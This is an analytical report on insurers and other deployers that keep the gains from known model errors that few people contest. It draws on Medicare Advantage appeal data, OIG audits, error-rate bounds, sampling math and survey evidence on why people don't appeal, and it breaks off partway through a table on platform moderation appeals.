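# Accountability when a deployer profits from known model errors that few people contest

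## The practice and how to recognise it

Insurers, banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. All of these models make mistakes. An organisation that wrongly refuses someone a payment keeps the money unless somebody objects, and often nobody does. Accountability becomes a question once the organisation knows roughly how often its model is wrong and keeps using it.

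A hypothetical health insurer uses a model to refuse 1,000 claims worth $1,000 each in one year. In 400 of these cases, the policy required the insurer to pay. The insurer knows this because its own doctors re-examined a random sample of the refusals, including ones that nobody had complained about. Fifty of the 1,000 claimants appeal and 40 win, all of whom had been wrongly refused. The insurer keeps the $360,000 it owed on the other 360 wrongly refused claims and uses the same model again the next year.

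The insurer here is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, whether or not it built it. Adverse decisions include refusals, charges and the removal of benefits. The error rate, the share of all adverse decisions that were wrong, is 40%. The contest rate, the share of adverse decisions that people challenged, is 5%. The overturn rate, the share of those challenges that led to a reversal, is 80%. Outsiders can usually find out only how many people appealed and how many won. Without the doctors' audit, nobody would know the error rate.

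### From the model to the courtroom

Much of the best evidence on real cases comes from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and under Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to cover those who choose a private plan (33 million people in 2024). Nearly all of them need prior authorization for some treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will cover it. Insurers require it mostly for expensive care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, to check that the care is medically necessary and to hold down costs. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that claims review usually comes after the care, when the insurer decides whether and how much to pay. A wrong decision in claims review leaves the patient with a bill, whereas a wrong refusal of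 prior authorization may mean that the patient goes without the treatment.

Insurers use models at both points. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The tools often check whether a patient meets the insurer's requirements, then draft a recommendation and the accompanying letter. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also told insurers in a February 2024 memo that an algorithm may assist with a decision but may not replace attention to the individual. According to the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, the memo rules out an algorithm that decides from a larger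 data set instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendation or the clinical notes.

Formally, a person reviews the model's output before a refusal, but how much that person adds is less certain. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* describes how a tool that only extracts documents, sorts requests and flags gaps can become the default gatekeeper because reviewers come to depend on it. Mello and colleagues worry that a machine-written summary suggests the "right" answer to the reviewer, though they concede that there is little concrete evidence about how these tools perform. In this report, an organisation counts as a deployer if its model shapes the decision, whoever signs it.

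The patient then receives a notice of denial. What can happen next in a Medicare Advantage plan, according to Medicare's own guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, runs through five levels:

| Level | Who decides | What starts it | Limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The plan itself | An appeal by the patient, a representative or the doctor | 65 days to file; the plan has 30 days to answer before treatment, 60 for a payment dispute, 72 hours if urgent |
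| Independent review | An outside review body | Automatic, if the plan upholds any part of its refusal | The same answering times |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge or attorney adjudicator | A request by the patient | 60 days to file; at least $200 at stake |
| Appeals Council | The Medicare Appeals Council | A request by the patient | 60 days to file |
| Court | A federal district court | A request by the patient | 60 days to file; at least $1,960 at stake |

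The independent review is the only step that starts automatically, and it does so only after someone has filed the first appeal. A patient who reads the notice and doesn't appeal never reaches a reviewer outside the insurer. Private insurance outside Medicare works in a broadly similar way, with an internal appeal to the insurer followed by an external review by an independent body if the patient requests one. Under either arrangement, if a hypothetical insurer issued 1,000 refusals and patients appealed 50, nobody outside the insurer would review the other 950.

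### Four conditions

A deployer engages in the practice when all of these hold:

1. A material share of its adverse decisions is wrong under the rules that applied to them.
2. The deployer knows this.
3. Few of the affected people contest.
4. The deployer gains from the wrong decisions that stand.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot observe that in advance, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, *p*, from what it knows about her, and lends if *p* is above some threshold *τ*. If it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the decision is "normatively incorrect" because it fails the bank's own aim. The refusal is also "epistemically incorrect" if the true facts about her put her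 real probability above *τ*, but the bank's model estimated it badly or its file had her salary wrong. Any bank that lends on probabilities will turn away some people who would have repaid, and it accepts this when it chooses *τ*, so an accusation that covered every such refusal would cover all decisions under uncertainty.

Insurance claims are somewhat easier to judge, since the policy usually depends on facts about the patient that already exist. A refusal is wrong if a competent reviewer, applying the policy to the full medical record, would have approved the claim. The share of wrong refusals that counts as "material" depends on what is being refused. One wrong refusal in a hundred might be intolerable for chemotherapy but unremarkable for a $20 refund.

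The second condition requires the deployer to know the model's error rate, not which decisions are wrong. The hypothetical insurer knows that about 400 of its 1,000 refusals are wrong but probably does not know which ones, so it cannot simply pay those patients. It can still re-examine every refusal, repair the model or switch it off. The definition leaves out motive, so it covers both a deployer that picked the model because of its errors and one that drifted into relying on them. Motive is hard to establish from outside, and the patient loses the same $1,000 either way, though some readers will find the definition too coarse.

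Changing one fact about the invented insurer at a time shows why each condition is needed. If its doctors had found ten wrong refusals instead of 400, these would be honest errors of the kind careful human reviewers also make. If nobody had checked, the insurer would not have known about the 400 errors. That would be negligence if an inexpensive check would have revealed the problem, and perhaps only bad luck otherwise. If 390 of the 400 wronged patients had appealed within the month and won, the insurer would have paid nearly everything it owed and also had to handle many appeals. The remaining harm would mostly come from delay, which can be serious for a sick person.

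The bank does not meet the fourth condition, because when it turns away a good borrower it loses the interest she would have paid. She may never complain, and the bank may know that its model is too strict, but the error still harms them both, so the bank has its own reasons to fix the model. The insurer has no such reason, because each wrong refusal that stands saves it money.

### Cases at the edge

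Some insurers may refuse coverage quickly on little information and readily reverse the decision when anyone appeals. Medicare Advantage looks a little like this from outside. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients and doctors appealed about one in nine refusals of prior authorization that year and won about four in five of those appeals, at least in part. Readily reversing refusals raises the overturn rate but doesn't help patients who never appeal, so such an insurer still meets the definition if it knows that many of those patients had good claims.

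KFF cautions, however, that a reversal may mean the original request lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The refusal was then defensible on the papers the insurer had, and counting it as an error seems harsh. Much depends on whether the insurer asked for the missing documents before refusing. If it knows that one call to the doctor's office would settle most of these requests and does not make it, it can hardly count the refusals as correct. Saving money on first decisions is a serious defence, but if it works, it justifies the practice rather than showing that the insurer does not engage in it.

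A public agency is a doubtful case for a different reason, since it makes no profit. Since January 2026 CMS has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, under which patients in traditional Medicare (the part the government runs directly) must get permission before having any of more than a dozen treatments. CMS hired technology companies to review the requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Government Accountability Office found that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

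"Gain" is best read as including money saved. A wrong refusal that stands saves the programme the price of the treatment at the patient's expense, and it makes little difference to her that the saving goes to a public budget. WISeR also shows how a safeguard can depend on complaints. The company forfeits its payment if a patient appeals and wins, but keeps it if a patient with an equally good case doesn't appeal. CMS also plans to adjust the companies' pay for clinical outcomes, including signs that a patient still urgently needed care, which could reveal wrong refusals that nobody appealed. Hanson also describes letters, sent in the pilot's first three months, in which the agency confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusal. WISeR therefore meets the condition about gain, but whether it meets the others depends on how many of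 its refusals are wrong and what CMS does when it finds out.

The hardest case is a deployer that buys or inherits a vendor's model and never measures how often it is wrong. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they use, and that one large insurer had adopted about 1,000 AI tools, too many for meaningful oversight. An organisation that buys a model is still the deployer when it uses it. But if it has never measured the model's error rate, then strictly speaking it does not know that rate, and under the definition it is negligent at most.

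A deployer may not be able to stay ignorant of its model's errors for long. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering after a hospital stay, at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. One contractor, naviHealth, had processed half of the requests, and the insurers later reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. The report questions whether insurers were training and overseeing their contractors properly. It is about a contractor's decisions, whatever tools were used to make them, but the same point applies to a vendor's model. The insurers decided the appeals themselves, so they had the results in their own files. Such results are not an error rate, but a deployer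 that has them can no longer say that it had no reason to check.

### Contestability

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision, though researchers disagree about what it covers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submitters treated contestability as a protection for individuals but did not agree on what it was. They were more definite about the steps it requires. A person has to know that somebody has made a decision about her and that she can challenge it, and she needs some explanation of the decision and a clear route to a review. Several submitters warned that this puts the burden on the person harmed, since nothing happens until she acts.

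*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) takes a broad view of contestability, in which a system stays open to dispute throughout its life, including during design. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) focuses more on individual decisions and describes "a credible second look", in which the person can see how to challenge the decision, gets a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receives an explanation and remedy that make sense. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability most narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the deployer revoke a decision.

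The narrow account is the most useful here because it separates two issues that are easy to confuse in the invented case. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the question of whether a model is reliable enough to use at all. This concerns the model's whole track record, and the developers and the deployer bear the burden of proof. Contestability concerns a single decision, and the affected person has to find the error. An insurer could therefore explain each refusal clearly and handle appeals fairly without ever disclosing that 40% of its refusals are wrong.

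Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. For example, an insurer might tell a patient to try physiotherapy for six weeks and then apply again for surgery. That advice helps if the refusal was right, but if it was wrong, she spends six weeks earning approval the insurer already owed her. Recourse takes the decision as correct, so the two sides can cooperate. A person who contests a decision believes it is mistaken, and the deployer may have good reasons to prefer that she never finds the proof. Huang and Grote mention loss of trust and legal liability, and in the cases this report covers, the deployer also profits from the error.

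The conflict affects what deployers choose to explain. A common kind of explanation gives a change that would have altered the outcome, and deployers can usually choose from many true ones. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. An employer that mentions only the experience is telling the truth but withholding his best ground for a challenge.

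Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful about what evidence can do. They expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and they look for evidence that should persuade a deployer by its own standards: wrong data about the person, overlooked facts that would have changed the result, or equally good models that give conflicting predictions about her. They acknowledge that this depends on the deployer staying committed to its own principles. A deployer that gains from uncorrected errors has a reason to be less committed, and it also holds much of the evidence. The patient may have her doctor's notes, but she cannot see what other models would have predicted.

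She also cannot see the audit, so only the insurer knows about the 40% error rate. Huang and Grote hold that evidence is sufficient to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. The error rate would arguably meet that standard for all 1,000 people refused in this invented example.

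## What appeal statistics reveal about error rates

Outsiders almost never see an audit like the invented insurer's, so they judge a model from its appeals, often by treating the overturn rate as the error rate. This can overstate or understate the errors. The invented insurer's overturn rate was 80%, twice its true error rate of 40%. If it had rejected all 50 appeals, its overturn rate would have been zero, but it would still have owed money to the same 400 people.

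### The range that appeals leave open

Let *c* be the contest rate and *w* the overturn rate. Suppose for now that every reversal corrects an error and that every refusal upheld on appeal was right. Let *u* be the share of wrong decisions among those that nobody contested. Then:

error rate = *c* · *w* + (1 − *c*) · *u*

Appeal statistics give *c* and *w* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The error rate therefore lies between *c* · *w*, if all the uncontested refusals were right, and *c* · *w* + (1 − *c*), if all of them were wrong. For the invented insurer, the range is 4% to 99%.

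The range is always 1 − *c* wide. A higher overturn rate shifts it up a little but does not narrow it, and nine in ten people would have to appeal for it to shrink to ten percentage points. Anyone who quotes an overturn rate as an error rate assumes that *u* equals *w*, meaning that the insurer wronged people who didn't appeal as often as people who did.

Medicare Advantage shows how little appeal statistics can reveal about error rates. According to KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Of those refusals, 11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of the appealed refusals were overturned. That means about 380,000 were reversed, 91,000 were upheld and 3.6 million were never challenged. The error rate was therefore between 9%, if every unchallenged refusal was correct, and 98%, if every one was wrong. The lower figure is still informative, because 380,000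 reversals represent a lot of care that doctors had ordered and insurers had initially refused to cover.

The ranges are equally wide for other groups of refusals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal site where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Customers appealed about 263,000 of 85 million refused claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. The table also includes KFF's figures for traditional Medicare and those from HHS OIG's study of nursing facilities.

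| Refusals | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Nursing-facility admission, Medicare Advantage, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Prior authorization, traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| Claims after treatment, ACA marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

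These ranges assume that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld refusal was right, and both assumptions are doubtful. If half of the Medicare Advantage reversals in 2024 were due to missing documents, and those refusals are counted as correct, the lower end falls from 9% to under 5%. Reviewers can also uphold wrong refusals, and allowing for that raises the upper end.

### Nursing-facility refusals in June 2024

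The most detailed recent figures come from the HHS OIG study that found insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed refusals. The study's 19 insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a MedPage Today news report, reports that the insurers refused about 13,500 of 109,400 requests (12%), that patients and their doctors appealed 2,445 of the refusals, and that the insurers reversed 2,313 of those.

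NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, according to HHS OIG, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Its owner, UnitedHealth, received 42% of all appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them. The other insurers together reversed about 91% of appealed refusals, so UnitedHealth alone does not explain the high reversal rate.

UnitedHealth refused about 5,350 requests that month and received just over 1,000 appeals, so its 99.7% overturn rate shows only that at least 19% of its refusals were wrong, not that nearly all of them were. The appealed refusals may have been so plainly mistaken that any second reader would have reversed them. Or UnitedHealth may give way to almost anyone who appeals, in which case an appeal hardly tests the first decision. Either way, the 4,300 or so refusals that nobody appealed remain unexamined.

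OIG wrote that the overturn rate shows that "some enrollees were initially denied medically necessary care" and raises concerns about refusals that nobody appealed. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers' trade group AHIP objected that OIG had disregarded the context of the refusals, including missing documentation and other administrative reasons. That is a reasonable objection to treating 95% as an error rate, but a weaker one to OIG's claim, which requires only that some of the 2,313 reversals corrected real mistakes.

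HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion study of the same insurers in the same month, gives further reason for caution about treating overturn rates as error rates. It covers two more intensive kinds of care after a hospital stay. Insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with one in eight for nursing facilities. On appeal, they reversed 36% of the long-term care hospital refusals and 43% of the inpatient rehabilitation refusals, where individual insurers ranged from 14% to 86%. If overturn rates were error rates, insurers would be much more accurate on the kinds of care they refuse most often. That could be true, but insurers may instead concede appeals more easily for a nursing facility than for a hospital.

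### Comparing markets

The rules of the appeal also affect how often insurers reverse their refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathered figures for 2025 that a federal rule now requires insurers to post on their websites. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 43% in the ACA marketplace and 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run the public programme for people on low incomes.

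Differences in the appeal systems may partly explain the gap. Medicare Advantage has automatic independent review, and the other two markets have no equivalent. KFF relays OIG's suggestion that Medicare Advantage insurers may therefore check their refusals more closely in the first round. If so, the 67% partly reflects that closer checking, and the lower figures elsewhere may leave out wrong refusals that a stricter review would have caught.

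A more basic gap in the new figures is that insurers need to publish only percentages. Without the numbers of refusals and appeals, a reader cannot work out how often people contest refusals, or even a lower limit on the error rate. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected every one or received none. KFF could not use appeal results for urgent requests because reporting them is optional and most insurers left them out. Insurers also do not have to break results down by treatment or give the reason for a reversal.

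The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 also doesn't establish a trend, because the 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 2025 figure covers standard requests at six large companies. KFF weighted those companies by enrolment instead of by how many appeals each received.

### Where "90% error" and "0.2% appeal" come from

Discussions of AI and insurance often repeat two claims, that UnitedHealth's model is wrong 90% of the time and that only 0.2% of patients appeal. Both appear on the second page of the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and the estates of patients filed against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The model, nH Predict, forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with six million others in a database. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know the model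 "has a 90% error rate".

Paragraph 47 gives the basis for that figure. It alleges that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials are reversed" on internal appeal or before an administrative law judge, so the 90% is an overturn rate. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove firsthand, and they cite no document for it. The next sentence adds that insurers lose over 80% of appeals about prior authorization, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. The complaint then moves straight from reversals to the "blatant inaccuracy" of the model.

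Another of the plaintiffs' allegations weakens that step. They say that when a patient's appeal reaches a judge, the companies usually default or agree to pay, so no case reaches the top of the appeal system. If that is true, a reversal by a judge is poor evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the company may simply have chosen not to fight. On the plaintiffs' account, a failed appeal is also poor evidence that the refusal was right. One of them says that an outside reviewer rejected her appeal while she still could not eat solid food or walk without help, and that she fell three days after going home.

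For the 0.2% figure, the complaint cites *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier KFF study in the series on HealthCare.gov plans. The data included nobody in Medicare Advantage. Customers of the HealthCare.gov plans appealed 90,599 of about 48 million refused claims in 2021, a little under 0.2%. These claims were for treatment people had already received, and only about 2% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing them concerned medical necessity, which is what the lawsuit is about.

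For nursing-facility admissions in June 2024, the contest rate was 18%, about ninety times higher. These admissions are much closer to the plaintiffs' situation than a marketplace plan is, but the comparison is also imperfect because OIG counted only requests for admission, while several of the plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth stopped paying partway through a stay.

Pollitz and colleagues also found that insurers upheld 59% of the refusals customers appealed and overturned 41%. The complaint combines the 0.2% contest rate from that study with a much higher overturn rate from another source. Even if both rates are accurate, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

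nH Predict may still be very inaccurate. OIG's later figure of 97% for naviHealth makes the allegation about reversals more believable. But that is again an overturn rate, and it covers everything the contractor decided, with or without the model.

### A random audit

A random audit avoids the problem because it selects decisions whether or not anyone contested them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports one such audit. OIG asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers to list every denial they issued in the first week of June 2019. It then randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials, 247 of which proved eligible, and 250 denied payment claims.

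Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file, and physicians read the records when the case depended on medical need. If a physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case, and OIG counted the care as necessary only if they agreed. A single physician could decide a case in the insurer's favour, so the procedure was biased, if anything, towards finding refusals correct.

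The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), as did 18.1% of refused payment requests. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare's rules do not contain. The industry's main explanation for reversals is missing documents, but in some of the audited cases the insurer already had them. For example, one insurer said that it lacked records of a patient's earlier treatment when the records were already in its file.

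The difference in years explains little of the gap between an error rate of 13% and overturn rates of 80% or 95%. In 2019, the year of the audit, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals across Medicare Advantage and won more than 80% of the time, according to KFF. Those figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 6% to about 99%, and the audit's estimate is near the bottom of that range. Solving the equation for *u* with an error rate of 13.3% gives about 8%. On these numbers, insurers were wrong in roughly four-fifths of the refusals that people appealed and about one in twelve of the rest.

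The most likely reason is that people choose which refusals to appeal. A doctor who knows the coverage rules will put her time into the cases she expects to win. The data only partly fit this explanation. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If people had already been picking the strongest cases, the extra appeals would probably have been weaker. Among the large insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51%. The 2022 figures for traditional Medicare fit better. People appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, while they appealed 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26%.

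New documents probably explain part of the gap as well. At least 6% of all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 were reversed, but OIG estimated that only 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. Some insurers may therefore have reversed refusals that OIG's reviewers would have called correct. The comparison is loose, because the audit covered one week and 15 insurers and missed any later reversals. If it holds, more of the errors are among refusals that nobody appealed, and *u* rises from about 8% to about 11%.

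The 95% for nursing facilities also differs from the audit because it covers a single service five years later, when one contractor handled half of the requests. OIG's sample covered services ranging from scans to spinal injections and contained too few wrong refusals to give a rate for each. Nursing-facility refusals in 2024 might have been wrong far more often than 13% of the time, but the audit can't show whether they were.

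The 13% may also not all have been errors under the rules at the time. Insurers based many of these refusals on their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS told OIG that insurers could add criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, and OIG could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of them. A rule that took effect in 2023 made it clearer that prior authorization in Medicare Advantage may not be stricter than in traditional Medicare, so an insurer that refused the same requests today would have less of a defence.

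The audit also shows what happened to the wrong refusals afterwards, which appeal statistics cannot do. OIG estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly refused 1,631 requests that week and had reversed 343 of them three months later, although the estimate of reversals rests on few cases. Most of the errors remained uncorrected even though the error rate was fairly modest and insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that anyone appealed.

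### How many cases an audit needs

An audit of this kind is small compared with the number of decisions it describes. For a simple random sample of *n* cases and an error rate *p*, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half. With 400 cases, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is then 0.25/400, whose square root is 0.025, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.9 percentage points. The margin is 4.8 points at the invented insurer's 40% and 3.3 points at 13%. The total number of refusals hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 400 files give about the same precision for 4.1 million refusals as for 13,500. The roughly 470,000 appeals of 2024 leave a range of possible error rates 89 points wide, and 400 files drawn at random would have narrowed it to ten points or less.

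OIG's interval is somewhat wider than the formula suggests because OIG sampled only 247 cases and did not draw them evenly. It took proportionally fewer files from the insurers with the most refusals to reduce their paperwork. Fifty files represented 5,177 refusals at the two largest, so each of those files had more weight in the estimate.

A margin of error of five points is small enough to distinguish an error rate of 13% from one of 40%, but not from one of 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. Rare errors are even harder to measure, since 400 chemotherapy refusals with an error rate of 1% would contain only about four mistakes. Estimating the rate separately for each insurer, contractor or model requires a sample of similar size for each one. The margin also accounts only for chance in which files are sampled. OIG's reviewers worked from the records that insurers sent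 them, so a larger sample would not have revealed a document that an insurer left out.

Any large insurer or regulator could carry out a few hundred expert reviews, and some already do part of this work. In its yearly audits of insurers, CMS checks whether a sample of refusals was appropriate, but OIG notes that CMS does not calculate a rate from the sample. UnitedHealth published its own audit in November 2026. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the audit examined how the company writes its coverage policies but not how staff apply them, so it contains no error rate for refusals. OIG has said that it will review a sample of case files on care after hospital stays. If it draws the files at random, the review could produce an error rate for nursing-facility refusals.

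## Why few people contest a wrong decision

Most of the wrong refusals in OIG's audit stood because nobody appealed them. Not appealing may have been sensible, given what the patients and their doctors knew at the time.

### The decision to contest

Suppose a patient reads her refusal and believes she has a chance *q* of winning an appeal. Winning is worth *V* to her, and appealing costs her *C* in time, money and stress. On average, she gains from appealing only if:

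*q* · *V* > *C*

Suppose the invented insurer wrongly refused a patient's $1,000 claim. An appeal would mean phone calls, a letter from her doctor and several worried evenings, and she would pay $300 to avoid all that. Her real chance of winning is 90%, so an appeal is worth $900 to her on average, three times the burden. But she believes her chance is 20%, which would make an appeal worth only $200, so she pays the bill herself. She would have appealed if she had put her chance above 30%, which is *C* ($300) divided by *V* ($1,000). Even with her pessimistic estimate, she would have appealed if the burden had been equivalent to less than $200.

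Losing can also carry a penalty *L*, such as late fees on a bill she left unpaid while she waited. She then gains from appealing only if *q* · *V* > *C* + (1 − *q*) · *L*. A $500 penalty would raise the chance of winning she needs to believe she has from 30% to 53%.

Few people do this calculation, and someone who doesn't know that she can appeal never faces the choice. The formula mainly helps sort the other reasons people don't appeal, each of which lowers *q* or *V* or raises *C* or *L*. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018), a study of how people deal with public programmes, divides *C* into learning costs (finding out the rules), compliance costs (filling in forms and gathering documents) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma).

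### Why patients don't appeal

In 2025, the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. According to its *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of those people appealed.

*Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023) found that 84% of people with a refused claim had done something about their biggest insurance problem, but only 15% had filed a formal appeal. The 15% figure is far above the contest rates that insurers report. People probably remember the refusals that mattered most to them, and some may count a phone call as an appeal.

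Many people who don't contest a decision are unsure whether they have the right to. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*, a news report on the 2025 survey, 56% of those who let a refused claim stand were unsure they had a right to appeal. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports that 34% of those who didn't contest a refused prior authorization were unsure of that right, and 32% didn't know whom to contact.

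Some people never learn there is a decision to contest. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal.

Others receive a reason but cannot check it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant rejected for "insufficient credit history". She understands the reason but cannot check whether the lender had the right data or treated similar applicants the same way. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained no such evidence succeeded in 1 of 11, while those who obtained some succeeded in 101 of 109. He warns that selection probably explains much of the gap, and he coded every case himself. The cases also include only people who contested a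 decision. But a person who cannot check a decision has little reason to think she would win, so her *q* may stay low even when she suspects a mistake.

Illness makes it harder to contest a refused insurance claim, and people who see doctors often are more likely to have a claim refused. Pollitz and colleagues found that 27% of adults who saw a doctor or other provider more than ten times in a year had a claim refused, compared with 14% of those with fewer than three visits. Some of the frequent patients will be too sick to spend weeks on an appeal.

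The evidence on poverty is less straightforward. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, asked insured adults about bills they thought their insurance should have covered. About 46% of those on low incomes (below twice the federal poverty level) had challenged the bill with their insurer or provider, and 48% of those on high incomes (at least four times that level) had done so. The two groups differed much more in why they stayed silent:

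| Reason for not challenging a bill | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the right to challenge it | 58% | 45% |
| Amount too small to be worth the trouble | 22% | 41% |
| No time | 16% | 36% |

Better-off people more often knew enough to decide that the bill was not worth fighting. That decision is reasonable even for someone certain of winning if the bill is $40 and she values the time and effort of an appeal at $300. Even well-informed people could therefore leave a deployer's errors uncontested if every error is small.

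Fear also keeps people from appealing, though in these surveys they seldom fear the insurer. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, some patients said their doctors or hospitals had threatened to send unpaid bills to debt collectors while an appeal was still open. Oscar, a man in his 30s, paid for lab tests his insurer had refused to cover because he feared the debt might hurt his credit.

Finally, 43% of those who did not appeal a refusal of prior authorization doubted that an appeal would make a difference. They may have been roughly right. Of the people who did appeal, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended, a quarter got approval for something else, and a third were refused again. In Medicare Advantage, about four in five appeals succeed, so the same doubt would much more likely be mistaken. None of these surveys asked people to estimate their chances, so nobody knows how often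 people are as far off as guessing 20% when the real chance is 90%.

### Copyright claims, social media and debt

Outside health care, many people also leave decisions unchallenged. YouTube's Content ID system compares each uploaded video with files from record labels, film studios and other rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. Rights holders choose the revenue over 90% of the time. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes.

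An uploader can win a dispute even if the claim was correct. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that YouTube also counts a dispute as won if the rights holder doesn't answer in time. But going on to appeal is risky. If the rights holder rejects the appeal and files a valid removal request, the uploader's channel gets a copyright strike, and she can lose the channel after three strikes.

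Rights holders can also ask YouTube through a web form to take a video down. Uploaders challenged 9.9% of those removals, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. This fits the formula, because an uploader loses the whole video in a removal but usually loses only the advertising revenue in a Content ID claim. However, the web form also attracts more false claims, so uploaders may have had better grounds for their challenges.

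The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) removes several of the obstacles that patients describe. A platform that takes down a post or suspends an account must tell the user, give a reason and let them appeal to the platform for free. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

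Even so, most decisions go unchallenged. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted the moderation decisions that each large platform reported for the second half of 2025. Dividing these into the complaint totals from Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, gives rough contest rates:

| Decisions | Contest rate | Overturn rate |
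|---|---|---|
| YouTube moderation, EU | about 14% | 10% |
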